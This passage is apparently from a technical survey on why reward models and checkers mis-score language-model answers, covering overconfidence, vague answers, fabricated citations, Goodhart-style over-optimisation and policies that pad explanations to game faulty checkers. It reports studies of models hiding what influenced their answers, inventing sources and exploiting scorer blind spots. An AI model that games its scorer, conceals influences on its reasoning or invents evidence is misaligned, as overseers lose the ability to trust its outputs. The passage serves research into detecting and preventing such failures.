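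Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the original and edited versions of one reward model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, to flag answers that stated conclusions with more certainty than their evidence or reasoning could justify. The paper gives no results for this measure, which is very close to the subject of this section. It does report sycophancy, which the instructions define to include agreement with a user's wrong or unsupported premise. For Llama-3.2-3B, 6% of answers were sycophantic before training, 11% after training with the original reward model and 3% after training with the edited one. There were only 100 test prompts, so each percentage point is a single answer, and these counts are too small to rely on.

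Of the two approaches to confidence, editing weakens the link between confidence and the score for both good and bad answers, so it may discard some of the real information that confident wording carries. Retraining on confidence scores keeps the link but makes it depend on which answer labellers chose.

### Vague answers

An answer may also need little evidence because its claims are vague. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being," which is hard to disprove. A reader would have more to check in an answer that said exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, and then explained how.

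Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether scorers favour vague answers. They collected 100 questions, most of them human-written questions about language-processing research, because such questions call for precise answers. GPT-4o answered each one. A language model then rewrote the answer to make it vaguer, and rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of machine rewriting should appear in both. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

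The scorers were four reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acting as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

- skew, the share of pairs in which the scorer favours the version with the exaggerated feature; and
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the scorer disagrees with the human majority.

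On vagueness, the reward models' average miscalibration was above 50%, meaning that they disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs and predicted human preferences no better than chance. They favoured vague answers much more often than people did, and the language-model judges showed the same tendency. The reward models did about as badly on technical jargon, but on list formatting they disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs.

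The human votes are an important control because vague answers often mention more aspects of a subject, and a scorer might reasonably value that breadth. If so, the human voters should have valued it too. But the votes only record which answer people preferred. Nobody checked which claims had evidence, and a vague answer may be entirely true. The result shows that these reward models give too little credit for checkable detail, which is a different fault from scoring invented facts highly.

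The four reward models are also best treated as one test repeated four times, because they all learned from the same preference data, which could have given them the same fault.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data, and their results hint at how large the bonuses might be. When only one answer contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this rate to a score difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. A bonus of that size has little effect when two answers differ in many other ways, but it could decide almost every pair in which the answers are otherwise equal. Skew and miscalibration depend only on which answer scores higher, not by how much, so a high figure on either may reflect a very small bonus.

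A small bonus can still affect training, because a policy can receive it on every answer. If the penalty weight β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, an undeserved bonus of 0.18 points would make an answer about 1.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to its plain equivalent.

Reward models may also err in the opposite direction, by favouring excessive detail. One of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used treats concreteness as a superficial quality that can mislead a scorer. An invented date, place or sample size would make an answer more concrete, but the pooled results do not show whether reward models reward such details. A reward model could favour vagueness on research questions and excessive detail elsewhere, depending on what labellers chose in each case.

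### Reasons that hide an influence

A language model's explanation of its answer is a claim about how the model arrived there. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether such explanations mention what changed the answer. They added cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and looked at cases in which the model switched its answer to match the cue.

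In one example, the question asks which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answers "Mississippian" without the cue, but switches to "Hohokam" when the cue is added. One response says that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another says that Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders and does not mention the professor. Both are wrong, but the first makes clear that its evidence is weak, while the second presents a false claim as evidence.

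Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score how well responses followed instructions, including responses that mentioned a cue's influence on the answer and responses that left it out. Excluding ties, the responses that left it out scored higher more often, for every model and every cue tested. They suggest that a reward model cannot detect that the cue changed the answer, so it may treat an honest admission as a hallucination. Such a scorer might penalise a true claim because it looks unsupported.

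This evidence is weaker than the evidence on confidence, partly because it relies on GPT-4o as a substitute. Chua and Evans did not have access to the reward models that developers had used to train the language models in the study, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

The second possible explanation is that the responses differed in more than whether they admitted a cue's influence. Responses that admit it often hesitate, or argue for one answer before giving another. The response in the example recommends a better answer than the one it finally gives, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for being incoherent. To rule this out, researchers could remove only the sentence that mentions the cue from a response, much as Leng and colleagues changed only the confidence score.

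A comparison between two DeepSeek models is consistent with the idea that reward models discourage such admissions. DeepSeek-R1, whose training mainly rewarded correct final answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, did so in 7%. But R1 writes out much more of its reasoning, which gives it more opportunities to mention the cue.

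### Citations

Citations are the most explicit sign of evidence, and a reader can check whether the cited source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied how often language models invent citations and whether a simple scorer would favour the models that do.

Naboulsi compared 12 publicly available models, taken from four stages of development for each of three base models. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training such as DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning or other adjustments.

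Each model answered 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation because Naboulsi had made up the work in question. There were four versions of each prompt:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two citations;
- the question with a request for a long answer, which did not mention sources; and
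- the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

An answer counted as fabricated if it cited at least one work that does not exist. Among post-trained models, 39.5% of answers to the plain question were fabricated, compared with 47.1% when the prompt asked for a long answer and 68.9% when it asked for citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the rise seen with the citation request, but not most of it. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions and between models gives a larger rise, from 34.2% to 73.7%.

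In base models, by contrast, the rate fell from 15.8% to 2.5% when the prompt asked for citations, largely because the models stopped citing anything. Naboulsi warns against reading this as caution. When he later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

These percentages are approximate. A language model with web search did much of the checking, and Naboulsi checked a sample himself. The process caught 78% of the citations he considered fabricated, and he agreed with 78% of its fabrication labels. Large differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

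These results describe policies. To find out what a scorer might reward, Naboulsi built a simple judge that uses only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they follow a conventional format, how plausible the authors' names look, and how plausible the publications look. It has no information about whether the sources exist. Naboulsi trained the judge on 14,400 answers by models from two of the families, then tested it on 3,600 pairs from the third. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the finished assistant. The judge favoured the assistant's answer in 85.78% of pairs.

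Naboulsi calls this a preference model, but it differs from the reward models described so far. Half of its training answers came from post-trained models, and it appears to have been trained to tell those answers from the base models' answers. If so, the 86% figure shows that citations help to distinguish assistants from base models, even in an unfamiliar model family, but not that people value citations or that a reward model trained on people's choices would score answers with citations higher.

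Naboulsi then checked which features were responsible by restricting the test to pairs with similar numbers of citations. As a control, he ran the same test on two post-trained versions of one model, from before and after DPO.

| Pairs included | Judge favours assistant over base model | Judge favours DPO version over earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% of 3,600 | 64.7% of 3,600 |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 78.8% of 2,283 | 58.1% of 2,914 |
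| Citation counts equal | 51.6% of 904 | 50.4% of 1,882 |

The judge's preference almost disappears when the responses have the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewards the number of citations, and that a convincing format and plausible names add very little.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. Of the 904 assistant–base pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, and the calculation treats a tie as half a win. The base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so most of the tied pairs probably contained no citations for the judge to compare. The judge favoured the assistant in 38 of the other 48 pairs, so format and plausible names may matter when both answers cite something, but 48 pairs are too few to be sure.

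Naboulsi's study does not establish that reward models taught these language models to invent sources, because he did not change any reward. He describes reward hacking as possible but unproven, and his data on the stages of training make a simple version of that explanation unlikely. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after DPO and at the final stage. In log odds, about four-fifths of the total rise came before preference training began.

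Another possible explanation is that the model is following instructions. If it is asked for two citations and cannot look up sources, it has to cite from memory. When it remembers no suitable source, it must either invent one or fail to do as asked, and supervised fine-tuning teaches models to do as asked. The request for a long answer does not rule this out, because it controls for length but not for compliance.

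Naboulsi also tested the more specific prediction that, if models invent citations because training rewards them for it, the rise would be steepest on questions about obscure but real works, but it was not. On the original 12 models the difference was small and could have been due to chance, and after he added three more models it was slightly in the opposite direction.

Preference training may still have contributed. In all three families, the average number of citations per answer rose by more than half between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, for example from 0.76 to 1.33 in OLMo 2. This could have happened because the preference data favoured answers with more citations or because it favoured longer answers, and the citation counts alone are not enough to tell which.

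### Trained reward models and constructed judges

An error is systematic if it tends to go in the same direction across many answers. There is good evidence that some trained reward models systematically over-score stated confidence, and that some systematically over-score vagueness. In both cases, researchers changed one feature of an answer, and reward models gave the wrong version a higher score. The evidence on confidence is cleaner because the answers were otherwise identical, but it comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

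The findings on hidden influences and citations come from two constructed judges, a chat model that followed a scoring prompt and a formula with four inputs. These findings show that a scorer with certain tendencies would reward unsupported claims, but not that the reward models developers use have those tendencies.

None of these studies compared a reward model's scores for real and invented citations in the same sentence. To do this, researchers would have a trained reward model score two versions of a sentence, one citing Stiennon and colleagues and the other citing the invented Harwick Readers' Survey, and repeat the comparison for many real and invented sources. If the average scores were equal, the reward model would be ignoring whether sources exist. If the invented sources scored higher, it would be favouring them, which is a more serious fault.

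Reward models can learn to mark down some unsupported claims. After Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model, it scored rejected answers higher when they expressed low confidence than when they expressed high confidence, and its ranking of ordinary answers hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which they labelled the vague, wordy or otherwise exaggerated answer as worse. Across the five features they studied, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

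The improvement suggests that these biases depend at least partly on the training data. But both methods work on features visible in the text, such as a number or a vague phrase, and an invented citation may look exactly like a real one.

There is some evidence that a language model's internal activations contain the information needed to detect fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained simple classifiers on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model as it processed its own citations, then measured how often each classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspect than a real one. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 43%, so it was of no use. One trained on real and fabricated citations scored 89% on citations from questions it had not seen.

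These results come from a single model, and the classifiers read its activations on text it had written. A reward model usually scores another model's text, and may not contain the same signal. The general classifier's poor result also suggests that training a scorer to recognise false statements may not teach it to recognise false sources. The scorer would probably need examples of invented citations, or a way to look citations up.

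## How these failures differ from ordinary reward error

Every reward model makes errors, and many of them do little harm. If we put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale, the proxy score of an answer is

$$r = g + e$$

where g is the gold score and e is the error. Optimisation pushes up r, and it will push up e whenever that is easier than improving g. The average size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the damage. It matters more which answers have large positive errors, and whether those answers tend to be good or bad.

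### Four kinds of error

Random noise varies from answer to answer and is unrelated to an answer's content or quality. A reward model fitted to a few inconsistent labels will have some of this noise, and more labels reduce it.

A stable bias adds the same constant to every score. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy with only this bias still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n cannot systematically lower the true reward. A bias towards a visible feature, such as length, is more serious because it changes the ranking. But the scorer can detect that feature, so developers can correct for the bias, as Liu and colleagues did by editing the weights of their reward models.

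Dai and colleagues looked for extrapolation error in out-of-support responses. For any one response, it is hard to predict whether this error will make the reward too high or too low. New comparisons of such responses should reduce the error, provided that the people comparing them can judge them properly.

A blind spot is a property that affects the gold score but that the scorer cannot detect. More data of the same kind will not remove it.

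### Evidence as a blind spot

A scorer that sees only the text of an answer can read its length, tone, wording and citations. Call all of this z. Let v be 1 if the answer's claims have evidence behind them and 0 if they do not. The scorer has a blind spot for evidence if

$$r = f(z) \qquad \text{while} \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid z, v=1] \neq \mathbb{E}[g \mid z, v=0]$$

The first part means that evidence doesn't affect the proxy score when z is held fixed, so two answers with the same z get the same proxy score even if one cites a real survey and the other an invented one. The second part means that evidence still affects the gold score.

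Supported and unsupported answers may still have different average proxy scores, because they often differ in wording or detail, which are part of z. A blind spot may also be partial. A reward model that has learned about many published papers can recognise some real citations, so its input gives it some information about v.

This definition does not require unfamiliar text. The plain sentence citing the Harwick survey is an example, and it might well pass BSPO's test for unsupported tokens.

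More labels would not help if the raters never look up the sources. Their choices would depend only on z, so a reward model fitted to them would learn how persuasive the raters find each kind of answer, and extra labels would only make that estimate more precise. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, extra comparisons did reduce over-optimisation, but there the gold model supplied the labels, so every new label carried information about the gold score.

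Having raters check answers would solve only part of the problem. The reward model could learn the average value of answers with a given z, and would mark down any style whose answers were often invented. But it would still give the same score to a real citation and an invented one that look alike.

### A worked example

Suppose that the quality q of a policy's answers, leaving fabrication aside, follows a standard normal distribution, and that the policy fabricates evidence in 5% of answers, regardless of q. An honest answer has proxy and gold scores of q. A fabricated answer has a proxy score of q + 1, because invented detail makes it look more complete, but a gold score of q − 6.

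If an answer has a proxy score of s, it is either honest, with a gold score of s, or fabricated, with a gold score of s − 7. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is fabricated:

$$p(s) = \frac{0.05\,\varphi(s-1)}{0.05\,\varphi(s-1) + 0.95\,\varphi(s)} = \frac{1}{1 + 19\,e^{0.5 - s}}$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The expected gold score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = s - 7\,p(s)$$

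For comparison, a second proxy has no fabrication and no blind spot, and equals q plus independent normal noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Quality and noise have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of any proxy score s, and the expected gold score is s/2.

| Proxy score | Share fabricated | Expected gold score with the blind spot | Expected gold score with random noise |
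|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | −0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 64% | −0.45 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 83% | −0.78 | 2.5 |

With random noise, a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average, but the expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score. With the blind spot, the expected gold score peaks at a proxy score of about 1.9 and then falls. At a proxy score of 5, it is well below −0.3, the average gold score for an answer picked at random.

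Optimisation would reach the falling part of the curve quite easily. About one answer in 34 has a proxy score above 2, one in 410 is above 3, and one in 10,000 is above 4. A training set of 100,000 such answers would include about 240 with proxy scores above 3, nearly half of them fabricated, so extrapolation does not explain the fall.

The gold score starts rising again when the proxy score is just above 5. By then nearly every answer is fabricated, and further selection mostly improves q. But the gold score does not pass its earlier peak until the proxy score reaches about 7.6, a level that roughly one answer in a trillion would reach.

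The expected gold score falls only if fabrication raises the proxy score. If it didn't, 5% of answers would be fabricated at every proxy score s, and the expected gold score would be s − 0.3, which rises steadily. The harm must also be large enough. With the same bonus of 1, the expected gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose if fabrication took 3 points or less off an answer's gold score. A blind spot is therefore dangerous when the hidden fault is serious and tends to accompany something the scorer rewards, such as confidence or many citations.

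The proxy with the blind spot also ranks ordinary answers more accurately than the noisy proxy, even though optimising against it is what eventually ruins the result. Given two random answers, it would pick the better one about 93% of the time, because most pairs contain no fabrication. The noisy proxy would do so only 75% of the time.

### Regressional and extremal effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao and colleagues relate their results to a 2018 classification of its forms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, as in the last column of the table. If X is a normally distributed gold score and Z is independent normal noise, the expected gold score at a proxy score of x̂ is

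$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is one half when the variances are equal. More noise makes it smaller but never negative, so the gold score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues observed gold scores that rose and then fell, and concluded that such noise could not fully explain this.

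Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens as optimisation moves answers away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even past the point where it helps. They add that we can also think of this as the proxy failing to depend on relevant features.

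These two descriptions are distinct. In the worked example, the proxy omits a relevant feature and the gold score falls, but the answers come from the same distribution throughout. A falling gold score therefore doesn't prove that the distribution of the policy's answers has changed. Retraining on recent answers might fix the problem with length, but it would fix the problem with fabrication only if somebody checked the evidence.

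### Noise with heavy tails

The reassuring result for noise holds only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can ruin optimisation even when they are independent of quality. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

A very high proxy score can arise in two ways. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variances, a score of 20 most likely consists of about 10 points of quality and 10 of noise, because two moderately unusual values are more probable than one extraordinary value. If the noise is heavy-tailed and quality is normally distributed, the score more likely comes from a single enormous error, and the answer is probably ordinary. In this case, as the selection threshold rises, the expected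 quality of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers.

A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose a policy takes all answers with proxy scores above some high value t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Each of these answers scores more than t, so they add at least c to the average proxy score. If the starting policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, these answers were already common enough that the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. A policy can therefore have a very high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point and no improvement in quality.

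El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent, and finds that the relationship between them also matters. Optimisation is harmful in one of its cases, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to occur where the true goal is low.

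A link of this kind can do damage without heavy-tailed errors. The error in the worked example is always 0 or 7, so it has no tail, but every error of 7 belongs to a bad answer. In a subtler example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors averaging zero, and all other answers have no error. This proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but very high scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value of the selected answers approaches 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because selection still favours answers near the top of the −1 to 1 range, but improvement stops with either limit.

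Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to also score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on Llama's text. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

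In a search for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, the best one found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting model. That policy would gain less than 0.03 points.

This suggests that heavy tails were not the main problem for those two models. The evidence is indirect because the tests measured scores, whereas the theory concerns errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a dependence between error and true value probably explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found, but acknowledge that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the public ones. A blind spot can create such a dependence.

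### Errors close to the starting policy

Keeping the policy near its starting point is not a complete defence, because the reward model can misscore common answers as well as strange ones. Wahi shows this with a small calculation in which a policy can give five answers. The most common answer has a probability of 0.5, a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0.90. The best answer has a probability of 0.16, a true reward of 0.90 and a proxy reward of 0.85.

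The policy's average true reward is 0.31 before optimisation. Best-of-2 lowers it to 0.18 and best-of-4 to 0.05, because the over-scored answer is easy to find. The KL divergence of best-of-2 is at most 0.19 nats.

Wahi also tries a proxy that over-scores two rare answers, with probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. Selection then raises the average true reward to about 0.68, more than twice its starting value, before further draws lower it towards 0.10. Both proxies are wrong about particular answers, but only the second gives useful guidance for a while. Wahi chose these numbers for illustration, so they do not show which pattern is more common in practice.

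Invented evidence may be closer to the first pattern. Naboulsi's post-trained models often fabricated citations even when the prompt did not ask for any, so a policy may not need to move far to fabricate more.

### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

Experiments with ordinary reward models cannot directly show what kind of error a scorer is making, because the gold score is also an estimate. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a narrow task where a program can calculate the true score.

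The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, such as an email that an AI agent wanted to send. Ten features describe each situation, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. The program can try every situation because there are only 124,416. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

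The policy sees the situation, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. Its true score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. P, the precision, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. R, the recall, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best.

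One explanation from training cited eight features when only three were relevant. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, which gives a score of 0.55. Citing irrelevant features is not quite the same as making claims without evidence, but in both cases the explanation presents something as grounds for a conclusion when it is not.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven faulty versions of this exact checker:

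- outcome-only, which checks the decision and ignores the reasons;
- sufficiency, which checks how far the cited features settle the decision;
- recall-only, which leaves out precision;
- noise, which randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, at rates of 5%, 15% or 30%;
- coarse categories, which cannot distinguish between related features;
- outdated rules, from which one rule is missing; and
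- a language-model judge, which reads the explanation to work out what it cites.

Each checker was tested for errors on explanations with known citations. Selection error is how often the checker favoured the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The tests also measured whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps against each checker, while the exact checker recorded the true score of every explanation. The true score was 0.731 before training. Two figures in the last column are from runs with different random seeds. Arunkumar and colleagues measured the selection errors and average errors only after this training had finished, on cases like those used in training. A test before training gave broadly similar selection errors but did not include the language-model judge.

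| Checker | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
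| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker had a blind spot that gave the policy a visible advantage. In the first run, the checker's average score on test cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell to about four with the exact checker. An extra feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so padding could raise the checker's score but not lower it. The policy also had a habit of padding before this training began, when it already cited five or six features.

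The recall-only checker led to the same behaviour by a different formula. Its average score reached 0.974, against a true score of 0.692.

The outcome-only checker ignored the reasons entirely, so it had the most complete blind spot, but it gave the policy nothing to exploit. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks. The training algorithm learns from score differences between explanations of the same case, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The true score drifted down slightly, to 0.714.

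Noise diluted the training signal. At a rate of 5% it did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the policy finished worse than it started. In the worked example, by contrast, noise slowed improvement but never reversed it. One likely reason for the difference is that randomly changing the list of cited features produces errors that depend on the quality of the explanation, since a perfect explanation can only lose marks while a poor one may gain some. The harm also depended on the optimiser. With an earlier training recipe that did not limit the size of updates, 15% noise drove the true score down to 0.083.

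Outdated rules, coarse categories and the language-model judge did little or no measurable harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly even when their scores were wrong. At the start of training, the judge seemed to score explanations too highly, giving an average of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. The judge's low selection error, which they measured afterwards, fits the outcome better than its high scores do.

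### How much worse are optimistic errors?

Arunkumar and colleagues also make a numerical claim, that checkers which score too high do 2.3 times as much damage as checkers which score too low, for the same amount of selection error. They fit the line

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact training, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that changed the policy. The slope β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

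The difference depends heavily on u. If we leave it out and fit the same published figures, the slopes are 0.60 and 0.76, so optimistic checkers no longer look worse. This is because the policy learned nothing from about half of the steps with the sufficiency and recall-only checkers, and from most of those with the outcome-only checker. The sufficiency checker and the checker with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about equal total damage. The stronger finding is that they failed in different ways. At the end, the sufficiency checker's score was close to perfect, while the noisy checker's score was lower than the true one, so a developer would at least have had a sign that something was wrong.

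Replication gave mixed results. Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in different software and ran the sufficiency checker ten more times, with two language models of similar size. The checker did some damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic checkers again had a steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2, although the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

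The study is also limited by its narrow task, its small models and its reliance on single runs for several rows of the table. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding policy on five real sets of access rules, where it had the highest average F₁ of the six models compared, at 0.779. The differences between models could have been due to chance, but padding did not clearly lower even the true score on those rules.

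### When training tolerates faulty rewards

Other recent evidence suggests that training can work even with quite inaccurate scorers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Language-model judges graded the answers against written criteria. Twelve models served as judges in training, and three stronger models evaluated the results.

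The judges that agreed most with the powerful models did not always produce the best policies. One judge, Gemma 4 26B, was on average only 1 percentage point behind the best judge available and achieved 95% of the possible improvement from training. Its grading cost about 99% less than grading by the powerful models. However, it was chosen after the results were known, so these figures may be somewhat flattering.

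Very poor judges did cause harm. LFM2 24B had an agreement score of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the smallest policy trained with it finished well below its starting level. Qwen3 8B scored about 0.76 on those questions, the same as Gemma 4 26B. Yet when Qwen3 8B judged its own training, it finished below its starting level, while training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best policies. The agreement scores cannot explain this difference. The type of error may, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

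These results are compatible with those of Arunkumar and colleagues, whose language-model judge also did no harm. A scorer can be wrong often and still train a policy well, as long as its errors mostly preserve the ranking of answers to the same question or do not favour anything the policy can easily learn to do. The tolerance for random errors is probably the most general part of the finding. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which random errors of up to 20% in checking computer code lowered performance by only about 1 percentage point. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang dispute even this, arguing in the title of a 2026 paper that noisy data is destructive to this kind of training.

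Systematic errors are less predictable. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a study by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which systematic checking errors caused anything from a delay to complete collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics in which randomly marking correct answers wrong did more damage than randomly marking wrong answers correct, so overly harsh scoring cannot be assumed to be safe.

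Plesner and colleagues used three evaluators that were also language models. Two human experts checked 50 of one evaluator's judgements and found no mistakes, but the researchers did not test whether policies had learned to exploit biases that the evaluators shared. The evaluators could therefore have scored unsupported claims, such as an invented medical reference, as improvements.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

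Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what an individual error does to the course of training. In the simplest version of their model, the answers share no features, and the training algorithm adjusts a number called a logit for each one. A higher logit makes the answer more probable. The logit of answer y changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

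where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its proxy score and V is the policy's average proxy score. An answer gains ground if it scores above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Two kinds of error are benign according to this formula. If an answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's starting average, the answer will generally become rarer, as it would with any other low score. The exception is when the answer was actually the best one. If the policy almost never gives an answer, a wrong score for it has almost no effect. This second guarantee weakens with longer training, because the probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially with training time.

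An error can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy may settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

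By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. The more obvious is scoring a bad answer above the best one. The other is giving a common bad answer a middling score, because that answer may never beat the best one but can still slow the policy's improvement for a long time.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to improve the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy. Their version ignores a ranking mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the measures with the resulting gains, which another reward model judged. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

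Shang and colleagues proved their results for a much simpler system than a language model, with a single prompt and the average effect of each update known exactly. The categories also depend on the policy. An error that is benign for a policy that rarely gives the affected answer may be harmful for one that gives it often.

If the scorer rewards citations, invented evidence would meet neither condition for a benign error, because fabricated citations are common and an answer with plausible references would probably score above average. If such an answer has low true value, the error is harmful even when honest answers score even higher, because the policy can settle on fabrication long before it learns to do better.

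## How proxy and gold scores come apart during optimisation

In the worked example with fabricated evidence, the expected gold score rose with the proxy score, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how trained reward models behave under increasing optimisation, and later work on over-optimisation still starts from their 2022 results. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two short formulas fitted the curves well:

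$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method and each reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight and the token probabilities that share the letter.)

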